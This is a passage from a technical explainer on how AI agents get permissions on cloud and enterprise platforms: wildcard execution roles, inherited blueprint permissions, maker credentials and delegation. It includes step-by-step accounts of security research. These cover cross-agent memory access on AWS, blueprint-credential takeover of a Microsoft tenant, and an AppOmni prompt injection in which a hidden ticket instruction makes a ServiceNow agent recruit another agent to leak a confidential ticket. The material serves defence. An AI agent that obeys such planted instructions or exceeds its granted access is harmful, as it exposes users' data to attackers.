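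The whole test took about four minutes, and the attacks took less than one. By default, CloudTrail, AWS's record of activity in an account, would have captured only part of the attacks. It logs image downloads but not reading and writing memories, using interpreters or calling agents. Customers can turn on logging for these, but CloudTrail still hides the text of a new memory record, so an investigator could prove that one agent had written to another's memory but couldn't see from the log what it wrote.

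Torkura gave the attacking agent a copy of the generated role, so the test confirms what the role allowed. It doesn't show that a toolkit downloaded that month would still have generated that role.

### Narrowing the memory statement

To correct a wildcard, the customer replaces the asterisk with the name of the resource that the agent needs. In a shortened example with an invented account number and memory:

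| Part of the statement | Generated version | Rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Allow | Allow |
| Actions | `CreateEvent`, `ListEvents`, `RetrieveMemoryRecords` | The same |
| Resource | `arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:us-east-1:111122223333:memory/*` | `arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:us-east-1:111122223333:memory/OrderMemory-a1B2c3D4e5` |

The order agent can do everything it could before, but only in its own memory. AWS supplies a memory's full name when it creates the memory, as an example in Classmethod's *I tried cross-account access for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory* shows, so the customer has to create the memory before writing or updating the role. A wildcard avoids this extra step, which may be one reason it appeals to people who write deployment tools.

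Suppose the retailer has 10 agents in one account, each with its own memory and a generated role. Each agent can reach all 10 memories but needs only its own, so 90 of the 100 links between agents and memories serve no purpose. If the retailer rewrites all 10 roles so that each agent can reach only its own memory, 10 links remain.

The benefit is uneven while the work is under way. After the retailer has rewritten k roles, there are 10(10 − k) + k links, which simplifies to 100 − 9k:

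| Roles rewritten | Links between agents and memories | Other agents that can reach a rewritten agent's memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 91 | 9 |
| 5 | 55 | 5 |
| 9 | 19 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

Rewriting the complaints agent's role protects the other nine memories from that agent, but the other nine agents can still read the complaints agent's memory. Instead of fixing its most sensitive agent first, a retailer should start with the agents that an attacker is most likely to take over, or give the sensitive memory its own policy that denies access to other agents. AgentCore has supported such policies since March 2026.

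These figures count only direct access. An agent that can still send requests to the complaints agent could request what a customer said last week, and the complaints agent may retrieve it from its own memory. Interpreters could provide another route if their roles include memory permissions. The retailer would have to narrow the policy statements that allow these routes too before it could rely on the lower number.

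Limiting a policy to one memory also doesn't separate the people whose conversations are stored in it. The order agent, for example, may keep records for hundreds of dispatchers in a single memory. According to AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon Bedrock Agentcore*, a policy can set conditions on the user or session for which an agent creates a record. In October 2026, AWS added a way to restrict each session to its own data even when many sessions share a role, but only for agents on the newer version of its runtime.

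### What AWS's tools generate now

AWS's current sample policy for an execution role has no statements for memories, interpreters or calling other agents. A customer who needs one of these permissions has to add it, and can limit it to a named resource. The sample policy still has the registry wildcard, so an agent with the sample role can download another agent's image and read the code, but it can't use a memory identifier that it finds there. AWS's toolkit guide includes a narrower registry permission that covers only the agent's own repository. Agents deployed as a code archive, without a container image, don't need registry access, and the sample policy for them leaves it out.

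The sample also lets an agent write to the logs of every AgentCore agent in the same account and region. It doesn't let the agent read the entries in those logs, but an attacker could add misleading entries to another agent's log, which might matter in an investigation.

However, a sample policy isn't evidence of what a tool generates. The policy in AWS's guide to the starter toolkit also lacks the memory, interpreter and agent-calling statements that Unit 42 found in a generated role. AWS may have narrowed the generated role since Unit 42 examined it, or the guide may never have shown the full policy. Torkura still described the wildcards as part of the toolkit in June 2026. Even if AWS has changed the toolkit, that wouldn't by itself narrow the roles already in customers' accounts.

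AWS now recommends the AgentCore CLI, a newer command-line tool, for new projects. It deploys agents through CloudFormation, AWS's service for creating resources from a written description. AWS's *IAM Permissions*, a guide for an early version of the tool, explains that CloudFormation creates the agents' execution roles with its own role, so developers don't need permission to create roles. But CloudFormation's role has administrator rights by default, and AWS acknowledges that CloudFormation could in theory create another administrator role for the developer to use. The guide proposes a permissions boundary to prevent this.

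*I tried deploying an AI agent to AgentCore using AgentCore CLI* (Jinno, 2026) tested a preview version of the tool in March. The tool created the roles and passed the memory's identifier to the agent as an environment variable. Downloading the image therefore no longer reveals the identifier, unless the image also contains it. Torkura recommends this arrangement, but it doesn't determine how broad the roles are. AWS rebuilt the tool for version 1.0 in October 2026, and the release notes describe the new structure but don't list the roles' permissions. Customers should check the role for asterisks after their first deployment.

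The console's behavior depends partly on role manager, an account setting that AWS (2026) introduced in August to create roles automatically. When it's on, AgentCore attaches a role without asking the developer to choose one, but the developer can still select another. AWS's *Create roles automatically with role manager* explains that the setting is off by default for most accounts. It's on for accounts that customers opened through AWS's new sign-up process, and they can't turn it off until they activate advanced features.

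Role manager could give agents much more access than the toolkit did. AWS's *Overview of role templates* lists the template for each supported service but has no entry for AgentCore. For AWS Lambda, a service that runs customers' code, role manager attaches a policy called PowerUserAccess. AWS says it can't know in advance which services the code will call, so the policy allows access to AWS services in general, except for managing identities, organisations and account settings. AgentCore also runs customers' code. If AgentCore got the same template, the retailer's new order agent could read the orders table and the payroll files from the start. AWS advises customers to disable role manager and narrow its roles before they put anything into production.

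### Deriving an agent's roles from its tools

A platform could avoid both wildcards and guesswork by granting only the permissions that an agent's tools require. Vectara's *Get agent identity* describes such a system in the company's platform for AI search and agents. Each agent has a service account that it uses to run tools. By default, the platform keeps the account's roles in line with the agent's tool settings. Customers can switch to a manual mode, in which the platform stops changing the roles.

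This ties an agent's access to the tools its builder chose. An agent with only a parking-information tool shouldn't get the roles that a file-reading tool needs. In automatic mode, the platform can also withdraw a role when a developer removes the tool that went with it, a step people tend to forget.

An agent's list of tools shows what it can do, but often not which data it should access. The order agent and the payroll agent might both have a database query tool. Unless the tool's settings also name a table, the platform can't determine that the order agent shouldn't read salaries. Even if the settings name the right table, text planted by an attacker could still make the agent use a legitimate tool for the wrong purpose.

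Some tools don't have a predictable set of permissions. A tool that runs code might need almost any permission, which is why AWS attached PowerUserAccess to Lambda functions. If a tool uses an interpreter or another agent, what it can access also depends on that interpreter's or agent's role. Platforms may also choose broad roles even for simple tasks. AWS uses EventBridge, a service that passes events to other services, as its example of a task with permissions it can define in advance, yet its template list gives EventBridge the same power-user template as Lambda.

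With automatic roles, changing an agent's tools also changes its permissions. A developer who adds a file-reading tool to the order agent gives it access to files at the same moment, and an administrator who reviews only permission changes made by people may miss it. Manual mode lets the administrator decide on permissions, but a tool's role may then remain months after the developer has removed the tool.

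## Microsoft: permissions passed down from a template

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID lets agents get permissions from a template. It is part of Entra, the service where customers keep their accounts for people and software. Each agent normally has its own identity, as on AWS, but an administrator can approve a permission once and pass it to every agent made from the same template. Microsoft designed this for customers who run many copies of an agent.

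### The objects in Entra Agent ID

Microsoft calls a customer's own Entra directory a *tenant*. Entra Agent ID uses four kinds of object:

- A *blueprint* is the template for one kind of agent, such as a sales assistant.
- A *blueprint principal* represents the blueprint in a particular tenant. A software company can publish a blueprint for its customers, and each customer that adds it gets a blueprint principal.
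- An *agent identity* is the main account that an agent uses. All agent identities come from a blueprint.
- An *agent user account* is an optional second account, for agents that need something only users can have, such as a mailbox. An agent identity can have one at most.

Credentials and permissions are in different places:

| Object | Credentials | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | Those for all of its agents | None, only settings about what its agents need and can inherit |
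| Blueprint principal | None of its own | Grants that agents can inherit, and the right to create agent identities |
| Agent identity | None | Its own grants, plus inherited ones |
| Agent user account | None | Its own, for example through membership of a group |

When an agent needs to open a file, the service that hosts it presents the blueprint's credentials to Entra. Entra returns a token for that agent, which the service exchanges for another token that the file store accepts. The agent identity has no password for an attacker to steal, but anyone who can use the blueprint's credentials can act as any of its agents.

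The blueprint principal can hold powerful permissions without being able to use them. Compass Security, a security-testing company that publishes a free Entra auditing tool, found that a blueprint principal's own tokens contained only permissions for managing agents. The tokens always included the right to create agent identities, even when neither the portal nor Microsoft's API showed that anyone had granted it.

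### How an agent inherits a permission

Suppose the furniture retailer has an agent in each showroom and wants the agents to look up employees' profiles. The profiles are available through Microsoft Graph, the interface that software uses to work with data in Entra and Microsoft 365. The permission reaches the agents as follows:

1. The developer lists the permission on the blueprint as one that the agents need. Administrators see this list when they review the agent, but it grants nothing.
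2. The developer marks Microsoft Graph as inheritable on the blueprint. This also grants nothing.
3. An administrator in the retailer's tenant grants the permission to the blueprint principal.
4. An agent needs a token for Microsoft Graph. Entra combines the agent's own grants with the ones it inherits and writes the result into the token.

As a formula:

> permissions in the token = direct grants ∪ (grants to the blueprint principal ∩ inheritable permissions)

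An agent can inherit *delegated permissions*, which it uses on behalf of a signed-in user, and *application permissions*, which it uses on its own behalf. Application permissions aren't limited to what one user can see. Datadog's research, discussed below, describes only delegated permissions as inheritable, but Microsoft's documentation includes both, and in a test by Compass, a new agent inherited an application permission.

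Agents can also inherit a permission that wasn't listed in advance if the software requests it later, an administrator approves it, and its service is marked as inheritable. Anyone who reviews only the original list will miss it.

Microsoft suggests leaving services with highly privileged permissions out of the inheritable settings, so that an administrator must decide separately for each agent. However, the developer controls those settings, and the developer of a published blueprint works for another company. If an administrator has already granted a permission to the blueprint principal, Microsoft's rules imply that the developer could activate it for every agent without new approval by marking the permission's service as inheritable.

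### "All allowed" and listed permissions

The developer sets inheritance separately for each *resource application*, which is a service that offers permissions, such as Microsoft Graph or SharePoint. With the setting "all allowed", agents inherit every permission that an administrator has granted to the blueprint principal for that service, but not the service's other permissions. They also inherit any permission that an administrator adds later. The developer can choose "all allowed" for delegated permissions and "none" for application permissions, or the reverse.

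A narrower setting passes down only the permissions on a list. If the retailer's developer lists only the permission to read profiles, a later grant to read groups won't reach the agents until someone adds it to the list. Semperis, which sells identity security products, found this option for delegated permissions documented only for the beta version of Microsoft Graph, with a maximum of 40 permissions per service. Semperis was also able to list individual application permissions, though Microsoft doesn't document that option.

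Microsoft's advice is inconsistent. *Manage agent identities in your organization* recommends starting with a list of essential permissions, because that follows least privilege and makes audits easier. But *Configure inheritable permissions for agent identity blueprints*, the guide developers would follow to set up inheritance, offers only "all allowed" and "none". A developer who wants agents to inherit anything from Microsoft Graph would probably choose "all allowed".

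The same guide gives a limit of 50 resource applications per blueprint. Microsoft's management guide gives 10, apparently from an earlier version, and Semperis gives 60. None of these limits would restrict an agent much, because Microsoft Graph counts as one resource application and covers users, groups, email and files.

### Where inherited permissions are visible

Microsoft states in its main article on inheritance that inherited permissions don't appear on an agent identity in the Entra admin center or through Microsoft Graph, and are visible only in the agent's token. Compass, which ran its tests in late May 2026, also couldn't see them when it looked up an agent identity.

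Semperis, however, found two properties in the beta version of Microsoft Graph that list an agent's inherited permissions, one for each kind of permission. It described them as recent additions, and Microsoft's earlier beta description of an agent identity doesn't include them. When Semperis looked up the same agent through the standard version, 1.0, the inherited permissions were missing.

The best reading of this evidence is that Microsoft's statement still holds for version 1.0 but no longer for the beta:

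| Where an administrator looks | Inherited permissions |
|---|---|
| The agent identity in the admin center | Not shown, according to Microsoft |
| The agent identity in version 1.0 of Microsoft Graph | Not shown |
| The agent identity in the beta version | Shown, separately from direct grants |
| The blueprint principal | Shows what an administrator has granted, but the blueprint's settings determine what agents inherit |
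| The agent's token | Shown, combined with direct grants |

Microsoft doesn't support the beta version for production use, so audit software may well rely on version 1.0. It could then report that a showroom agent has no permissions when the agent can read every employee's profile. An administrator can avoid this error by comparing the blueprint's inheritable settings with the blueprint principal's grants. Microsoft's *View and manage agent identity blueprints in your tenant* explains how to find them in the admin center.

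### One permission and 30 agents

Suppose the retailer has 30 showroom agents, all from one blueprint with Microsoft Graph set to "all allowed". Two of the showrooms share staff, and only their agents need to read employees' profiles. An administrator can grant the permission to the blueprint principal or directly to those two agents:

| | Grant to the blueprint principal | Grants to the two agents |
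|---|---|---|
| Grants to make | 1 | 2 |
| Agents that can read profiles | 30 | 2 |
| Agents with access they don't need | 28 | 0 |
| A new agent from the same blueprint | Can read profiles from the start | Can't read profiles |
| Grants to remove later | 1 | 2 |

Here, inheritance saves the administrator one grant and gives 28 agents access they don't need. If *m* of the 30 agents need a permission, inheriting it saves *m* − 1 grants and creates 30 − *m* unnecessary links. If 25 agents need it, inheritance saves 24 grants and creates five unnecessary links, which might be reasonable for a harmless permission. Inheritance works best for the basic permissions that all the agents use.

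Direct grants also take more work than the table shows. According to Microsoft, Entra's usual process for requesting an administrator's approval doesn't work correctly for agent identities, so users have to contact an administrator themselves. An administrator who expects more such requests may prefer to approve the permission for all 30 agents at once.

Direct grants protect the profiles if an attacker fools one of the other 28 agents with planted text, because that agent has no permission to read them. They don't help if someone takes over the blueprint's credentials, since that person can act as either of the two agents that have permission. A separate blueprint for those two agents would help in both cases. The administrator would still need to make only one grant, only those two agents would inherit it, and the credentials of the other 28 agents' blueprint couldn't be used to act as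 them.

When the retailer withdraws a permission, it also needs to check for direct grants. Entra combines direct and inherited grants, so if an administrator has granted the same permission both ways, removing it from the blueprint principal leaves the direct grant in force.

### Agents in Foundry

Foundry is Microsoft's platform for building and running agents. Whether agents in a Foundry project share an identity depends largely on when the customer created them.

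In the older model, all unpublished agents in a project share one agent identity and one blueprint. Microsoft says that agents in development usually need similar access, and that a shared identity lets developers test new agents without setting up permissions for each one. It also warns that the shared identity increases the damage a compromise could cause, and advises customers to publish an agent that needs tighter control.

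Publishing an agent in this model gives it a new identity and blueprint, but the roles assigned to the shared identity don't carry over. An administrator has to assign them again. Until then, Microsoft warns, tools that worked in development can fail with authorization errors. These errors are inconvenient but fairly safe. Reassigning the roles gives the administrator a chance to leave out any that the agent never needed, although someone in a hurry might copy them all.

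Microsoft's *Migrate from agent applications to the new agent endpoint and publishing experience* describes a newer model, in which each agent gets its own identity and blueprint as soon as a developer creates it. Publishing the agent doesn't change the identity or its permissions. A blueprint normally has only one agent, so no other agent inherits its permissions. Customers can still use their own blueprint for several agents, which makes the 30-agent problem possible again.

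Agents created before the change still use the shared identity. Microsoft plans to let customers upgrade them, but for now customers have to recreate each agent with the same instructions, tools and model, and assign its roles again. They should also check which roles remain on the shared identity, because any older agents in the project can still use them.

The two models can be hard to tell apart from outside. *Foundry Agent App ID keeps changing* (Teixeira, 2026) describes an agent whose requests to a company's tool sometimes arrived under the agent's own identity and sometimes under the project's. A Microsoft moderator replied that this was expected and suggested either accepting both identities or moving fully to the newer model. If the tool accepts the project's identity, it can no longer distinguish that agent from others that use it.

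### Agents in Copilot Studio

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents with little or no programming, gives each agent its own identity, but all Copilot Studio agents in a tenant share one blueprint. Administrators originally had to turn on agent identities for each environment, a container for apps and agents. By July 2026, Microsoft was assigning them to new agents automatically, according to Collab365's *Copilot Studio agents now receive Entra identities*. Microsoft tells customers who want to move an older agent to an agent identity to create a new agent.

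Because the whole tenant shares one blueprint, an inheritable permission that an administrator grants to the blueprint's principal could reach agents as different as a prototype that answers questions about parking and one that handles payroll. Microsoft directs customers to manage these agents' permissions through the Power Platform admin center, which also applies data loss prevention rules.

Microsoft has made some of these permissions easier to see by showing connector permissions on the agent identity in Entra. Connectors are ready-made links that Copilot Studio agents use to reach other services. The permissions shown don't always cover everything an agent can reach, since some agents also act with the access of their maker or a user.

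### What control of a blueprint gives an attacker

Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026), a three-part study, examined what an attacker could do with a blueprint. Datadog sells security monitoring, including alerts for suspicious activity by agents. Its researchers used two tenants, one for a parent company and one for its subsidiary. The parent published a blueprint, and the subsidiary used it to create an agent that helped employees who couldn't sign in. The agent could read user profiles and issue temporary passes for accounts.

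Datadog Security Labs then carried out an attack:

1. The attacker starts with a stolen account at the parent company that has the Agent ID Administrator role, and uses it to add a new credential to the blueprint.
2. The blueprint has no agents in the parent's tenant, so the attacker looks for other tenants. A guest account reveals the subsidiary's domain.
3. The new credential also works in the subsidiary's tenant, where the attacker signs in as the blueprint principal and finds the agent.
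4. The attacker gets a token for the agent and uses it to issue a temporary pass for a Global Administrator, the most powerful role in a tenant.
5. The pass lets the attacker sign in as that administrator without a password or a second authentication step.

The attacker gained full control of the subsidiary's tenant without first having an account there. But the attack needed a privileged account at the parent and an agent with a dangerous permission in the subsidiary, and the test can't show how often real companies have both. The agent also hadn't inherited its permissions, so turning off inheritance wouldn't have prevented the attack.

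Datadog acknowledges that ordinary applications used in several tenants carry the same kind of risk, but it is concerned that one blueprint can control many more identities, up to 250 per tenant by its count. Microsoft applies that limit only to non-Microsoft platforms that create agents with application permissions. Foundry and Copilot Studio are exempt, so their blueprints could control more than 250 per tenant.

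Compass tested who can gain such control. In about two weeks, it made roughly 460 attempts to change blueprints, blueprint principals and agent identities, using different roles, ownership settings and Graph permissions. Only 60 succeeded, which suggests that Microsoft has separated these rights fairly well. For example, the administrators who manage ordinary applications couldn't take over agents, and neither could a *sponsor*, the person accountable for an agent. But a blueprint's owners and anyone with the Agent ID Administrator or AI Administrator role could make every change that Compass tried on that blueprint, including adding credentials.

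Ownership may be the easiest of these to overlook, because an owner doesn't need an administrator's role. In Compass's demonstration, a blueprint's owner added a credential, acted as an agent that could assign roles, and made their own account a Global Administrator. The agent already had a dangerous permission, as in Datadog's attack.

Another attack by Compass did depend on inheritance. The attacker creates a blueprint with Microsoft Graph set to "all allowed" and sends an approval link to an administrator at another company. If the administrator approves the blueprint and the permissions it requests, an attacker who knows the name of one valid user in the victim's tenant can create a new agent there. The new agent immediately inherits the approved permissions, which it would otherwise start without. In the test, these permissions let the agent add credentials to the company's existing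 applications, which the attacker could then impersonate.

Neither company reports a response from Microsoft, and most of what they demonstrated follows from the intended design. Microsoft presents the link between a blueprint and its agents as a safety feature because an administrator can stop all of the agents at once by disabling the blueprint. This is useful in an emergency, but the link also lets one stolen credential work for all of them.

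Microsoft did fix a related problem that wasn't part of the design. *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach*, by Silverfort, another company that sells identity security products, reported that people with the Agent ID Administrator role could also take over service accounts unrelated to agents. Microsoft removed that ability after Silverfort told it about the problem. The role can still control blueprints, so the fix doesn't stop Datadog's attack.

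### What Microsoft blocks, and what it leaves open

Microsoft bars agents from many powerful roles and permissions, even if an administrator wants to grant them. An agent can't be a Global Administrator, for example, or receive the permission to change all user accounts. Microsoft's preview list of blocked Graph permissions also included those for reading all files and chats. Microsoft reasons that these powers were designed for careful human administrators, whereas an agent could act quickly and unpredictably on a large scale.

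Compass tried to assign 1,041 permissions from 79 services to agent identities. Microsoft blocked 97 of them, or about 9%. That percentage isn't very informative, since many of the other 944 may be harmless. The six allowed Graph permissions that Compass classed as dangerous are more worrying, because some have nearly the same effect as blocked ones. Microsoft blocks `Application.ReadWrite.All`, which lets software manage all applications, but allows `Application.ReadUpdate.All`, which is enough to add credentials to existing ones.

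Datadog's attack used a similar gap. Microsoft's preview list blocks a general permission to change users' sign-in methods, but the researchers could assign one that covers only temporary passes. In July, Datadog Security Labs reported that agents could still receive permissions of this type. These aren't default permissions, because an administrator has to grant them, but the administrator may assume Microsoft has already blocked any that could lead to a takeover.

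The limits on roles also have gaps. Semperis tried to give agent user accounts each of the 32 Entra roles that Microsoft marks as privileged, and succeeded with three: Global Reader, Security Reader and AI Administrator. The first two mainly let an agent view things, but AI Administrator is more powerful. Compass found that this role can control blueprints, so an agent that holds it might be able to take over other agents, though neither company reports testing this.

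Semperis could also assign powerful roles that Microsoft doesn't mark as privileged, such as Exchange Administrator, which manages a company's email system. Microsoft's rules allow this, because its list of roles for agent identities includes them, even though the accompanying text limits agents to "lower privileged roles". The list also now includes Security Reader, which Compass had found missing and proposed adding.

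Compass found no comparable restrictions on Azure roles, which control access to databases, storage and other resources in Microsoft's cloud. Agent identities could even be given Owner, a role that gives full control over a resource and lets its holder grant access to others. Microsoft advises customers to assign narrow Azure roles on individual resources, but Compass found nothing that enforced this. The retailer can therefore make an agent the owner of the storage that holds its payroll files, even though it can't make one a Global Administrator. Agents don't inherit Azure roles from a blueprint, so granting Owner to the blueprint principal wouldn't make all 30 showroom agents owners.

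## Access borrowed from people: users, makers and connected accounts

An agent with its own identity may still use a person's access for part of its work. For example, a Copilot Studio agent can have an Entra agent identity and still open a file with an employee's credentials.

Agents borrow access from people in three ways. With delegation, also called on-behalf-of access, the agent acts for whoever is using it. An agent can also use credentials that its builder stored, which gives every user the builder's access. Or it can work through accounts that someone connected earlier, such as a mailbox or calendar, sometimes when that person isn't there.

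### How an agent gets a token for its user

Suppose the furniture retailer's payroll manager asks an agent for last month's overtime total, which is in a file in the company's file store. With delegation, the agent gets access roughly like this:

1. The payroll manager, or an administrator on behalf of all employees, consents to the agent reading files for its users. This usually happens only once.
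2. The payroll manager signs in, and the agent receives a token that identifies them. The file store wouldn't accept this token, because the company's identity provider (the service that handles sign-in) issued it for use with the agent.
3. The agent's software sends the token to the identity provider, proves its own identity, and asks for a token for the file store.
4. The identity provider checks the first token and the consent. It then issues a second token, which names the payroll manager as the user and the file store as the recipient, and lists the scopes that someone approved.
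5. The file store checks the second token and whether the payroll manager may open the file.

If a dispatcher asks the same question, the file store denies access. WorkOS, which sells sign-in and identity products, contrasts this with a payroll agent that runs on a shared service account and will reveal a colleague's pay if someone asks in the right way.

The form of borrowing also affects what the file store can log:

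| Credentials the agent uses | Person in the file store's log | What the log may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The current user's | The user | Whether the user wanted this action or planted text caused it |
| The builder's | The builder | Who asked |
| A connected account's | The account's owner | Whether the owner or the agent acted |

Some services also record the agent, as Google's logs do for delegated calls. When agents use shared credentials, the platform can keep its own record of who made the request. Glean, whose workplace platform lets administrators register shared credentials for agents, logs the user or schedule that started each run. To learn who requested a particular file, an investigator would still have to match Glean's entry with one in the file store's log.

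### When everyone gets the builder's access

Microsoft calls the person who builds a Copilot Studio agent its *maker*. Suppose the retailer's finance manager makes an agent to answer questions about budgets. The manager adds a tool that reads the finance folder, connects the tool using their own account, and shares the agent with 200 colleagues. Only ten of them can open the folder themselves, but the other 190 can now ask the agent about its contents. The file store receives the finance manager's credentials and returns whatever the tool requests, which might include salary reviews or a plan to close two showrooms.

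The folder's permissions haven't changed, so an administrator who checks them will count 11 people with access, although 201 can now get information from it. The manager could instruct the agent to discuss only budgets, but a cleverly worded question might get around that instruction. A tool that can open only one budget spreadsheet would be much safer than one that can search everything the manager can read. If the tool can also edit files, colleagues can make changes in the manager's name.

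The agent's access can also change with the manager's job. If the manager becomes finance director and gains access to board papers, a tool that searches the manager's files can find those papers too, and all 200 colleagues can then find them through the agent.

Microsoft acknowledges that maker credentials can let users see data or take actions that only the maker's account permits. Copilot Studio still allows both maker and user credentials by default, and the maker chooses between them for each tool. Microsoft recommends maker credentials for low-risk uses, such as fetching a weather forecast, and user credentials for data that only some people may see. Under that advice, the finance manager should have chosen user credentials, but the default settings allowed either.

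An administrator can forbid maker credentials for an environment or a group of environments. According to a Microsoft notice republished by the IT company itelio, this control was due for general release on August 25, 2026, with the block off by default. Once turned on, the block applies to existing agents as well as new ones, so the finance agent would start prompting each colleague to sign in and would then retrieve only what that colleague could already open. The block also covers Power Automate flows (automated sequences of steps that an agent can use as tools) and other stored credentials such as API keys.

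However, the block breaks agents that run on a schedule or in the background, because nobody is there to sign in. A company that needs such agents could keep them in a separate environment where it allows maker credentials, and share them with only a few people. User sign-in for tools also doesn't work everywhere Copilot Studio agents can run. Microsoft supports it in Teams and SharePoint, for instance, but not in mobile apps, so a maker who wants to put an agent in a mobile app has a practical reason to use their own credentials for tools that require sign-in.

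### Running users in ServiceNow and Salesforce

ServiceNow, whose software companies use for IT support and other internal services, lets administrators choose an agent's *running user*, the identity whose permissions it has while it works. The default, a "dynamic user", gives the agent the permissions of whoever invokes it. The alternative is an "AI user", a separate account with a fixed set of roles. Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, suggests an AI user when an agent needs greater or different permissions than the person invoking it.

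That can be reasonable. An employee might need to know whether a laptop is in stock without having access to the whole inventory. But the agent then uses the AI user's roles for everyone who can invoke it, so it matters who can invoke it. By default, ServiceNow requires administrators to select the roles that may invoke an agent, though they can also open it to all signed-in users or even to guests.

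Administrators can add a *role mask*, a list of permitted roles, to an agent that runs as a dynamic user. The agent then has only the roles on the list that the person using it also holds. ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents*, updated in November 2026, warns that without a mask the agent inherits all of that person's roles.

ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* explains how masks combine when a workflow calls an agent and the agent uses a *skill*, one kind of tool:

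> roles for the skill = user's roles ∩ workflow's mask ∩ agent's mask ∩ skill's mask

Suppose an IT manager has four roles, for tickets, equipment, personnel cases and administration:

| Mask applied | Roles that remain |
|---|---|
| None | Tickets, equipment, personnel cases, administration |
| Workflow: tickets, equipment, personnel cases | Tickets, equipment, personnel cases |
| Agent: tickets, equipment | Tickets, equipment |
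| Skill: tickets | Tickets |

As long as each component runs as a dynamic user, the roles can only shrink. If the agent in the middle runs as an AI user, it has all of that account's roles, and the masks don't apply to it. Under ServiceNow's rules, a tightly masked workflow could then call an agent that has an administration role the workflow lacks, if the workflow's remaining roles allow it to invoke that agent.

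Masks can also widen over time. ServiceNow lets several business units independently add roles to the same agent's mask. If the personnel department adds its role to the ticket agent's mask, the agent can also use that role when the IT manager runs it, even if the ticket is only about a broken printer.

Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, similarly distinguishes agents for employees from agents for customers. It describes employee agents as logged in as the person they help, so a manager and a junior colleague can use the same agent and see different data. Agents for customers typically run under a user account assigned to the agent, since most customers have no account in the company's system. When answering one customer, the agent can therefore draw on anything its account can access, including other customers' records, unless its tools restrict the search.

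### Agents that recruit other agents

Even with delegation, planted text can exploit a powerful user's access. AppOmni, which sells security products for online business software, demonstrated this with Now Assist, ServiceNow's AI product. (ServiceNow (2026) began renaming it ServiceNow Otto in July.) Now Assist agents could ask one another for help even when nobody had put them in the same workflow. AppOmni found that three default settings made this possible:

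- Both of the language models that customers could choose for these conversations supported agent discovery, the search for another agent that can do a task.
- Agents that a customer published to the same chat channel automatically joined the same team.
- Published agents were automatically "discoverable", so the others on their team could find them.

Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, put two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a channel that only an administrator could use. One read and categorised support tickets. The other could read, create and update records. Costello also created an ordinary user who could submit tickets but couldn't read other people's. The attack then went as follows:

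1. The ordinary user submits a ticket with hidden instructions in its description. They tell any agent that reads it to copy the contents of another, confidential ticket into this one, and to find other agents if it can't do so alone.
2. The administrator asks the first agent to handle the new ticket.
3. The agent reads the instructions and recruits the record-management agent.
4. That agent runs with the administrator's permissions, so it can open the confidential ticket and copy its contents.
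5. The ordinary user opens their own ticket and reads the result.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello used more complex instructions to make an agent give a malicious user the administrator role, and sent the contents of records out by email.

ServiceNow told AppOmni the behavior was intended and updated its documentation to explain it. When The Hacker News (2025) reported the research that November, Costello also said the behavior "isn't a bug in the AI" and attributed the problem to the default configuration.

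The defaults let the first agent recruit the second, but the attack also needed tools that could act without anyone's approval. AppOmni recommends running powerful tools in supervised mode, where a person reviews each action, and putting agents with different tasks in separate teams. Costello doesn't report how many attempts failed, so the research shows that the attack can work but not how reliably. AppOmni also used the article to introduce a product that detects such attacks.

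The defaults date from 2025 and may have changed. ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Assistant Designer*, updated in March 2026, still describes a switch that controls whether each agent is discoverable. ServiceNow's defaults are stricter for some other callers. In *Microsoft Teams channel management AI agent*, the settings that let third-party agents and ServiceNow's "AI specialists" use that agent are off by default.

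Delegation also depends on the platform correctly identifying the user. If an attacker can pose as an administrator, limiting the agent to the administrator's permissions offers no protection. Costello found another flaw that let someone without a login impersonate a ServiceNow user and do whatever that user was allowed to do. The Hacker News (2026) reports that ServiceNow fixed most of the instances it hosts on October 30, 2025, and that there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

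### Connected accounts in ChatGPT and Claude

OpenAI's and Anthropic's hosted agents can reach email, calendars, files and other services through accounts that people connect. When someone connects a Google account to ChatGPT, Google lists the permissions that ChatGPT requests. OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* explains that the user has to approve all of them for the apps they selected. To grant fewer permissions, they have to select fewer apps. ChatGPT can then do no more with the account than its owner could.

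Separate settings determine when ChatGPT must ask before using this access. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, the options can include asking every time, reading freely but asking before making changes, and automatically approving low-risk actions. Extra review may be needed for actions such as sending messages, deleting files, changing who can see something and spending money. For some individual apps and accounts, a user may also be able to allow all supported actions without further approval.

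These settings work inside ChatGPT and don't reduce the access Google has granted. If a user grants permission to send email and then tells ChatGPT to ask before sending, the token can presumably still be used to send email, so the user is relying on OpenAI's software to ask.

OpenAI doesn't describe a fixed end date for a connection. Access through an account stops when the user disconnects it, and the connected service may also let the user withdraw permission. But disconnecting an account doesn't delete what ChatGPT has already saved from it in conversations, files or memories.

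This matters more for *dots*, OpenAI's personal agents, which can work without a new request. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* describes the rules OpenAI published when it launched dots in September 2026. On its own initiative, a dot could read connected sources and save private notes, but its research tools couldn't send messages or change content through plugins. Users couldn't view or edit individual memories the dot had saved, and could delete them only by resetting the dot, which also erased its conversations and scheduled tasks.

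In December, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced that dots could, with the user's approval, sign in to websites using saved passwords. This can give a dot broader access than a connected account, whose token can have a narrow scope, because a website normally treats anyone who signs in with the password as the account's owner. Users must approve every purchase that a dot makes through OpenAI's payment service, which also hides the card number from the dot. Dots were off by default for companies on the Enterprise plan in September but on by default by December.

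Companies can also build shared agents, called workspace agents, in ChatGPT. For each connected app, the builder chooses whether the agent uses the account of whoever runs it or a shared, "agent-owned" account. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* recommends a service account for the shared option. But builders can use their own account if their company allows it, which recreates the finance manager's problem.

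By default, workspace agents ask before every action that changes something in a connected app. This wouldn't stop the 190 colleagues from reading the finance folder, since reading changes nothing. Builders can add constraints, such as letting an agent read only one document. OpenAI cautions that these constraints limit what the agent can request but don't filter what the app returns. If a builder stops an agent from searching email for "confidential", a search for "showroom" can still return a confidential message.

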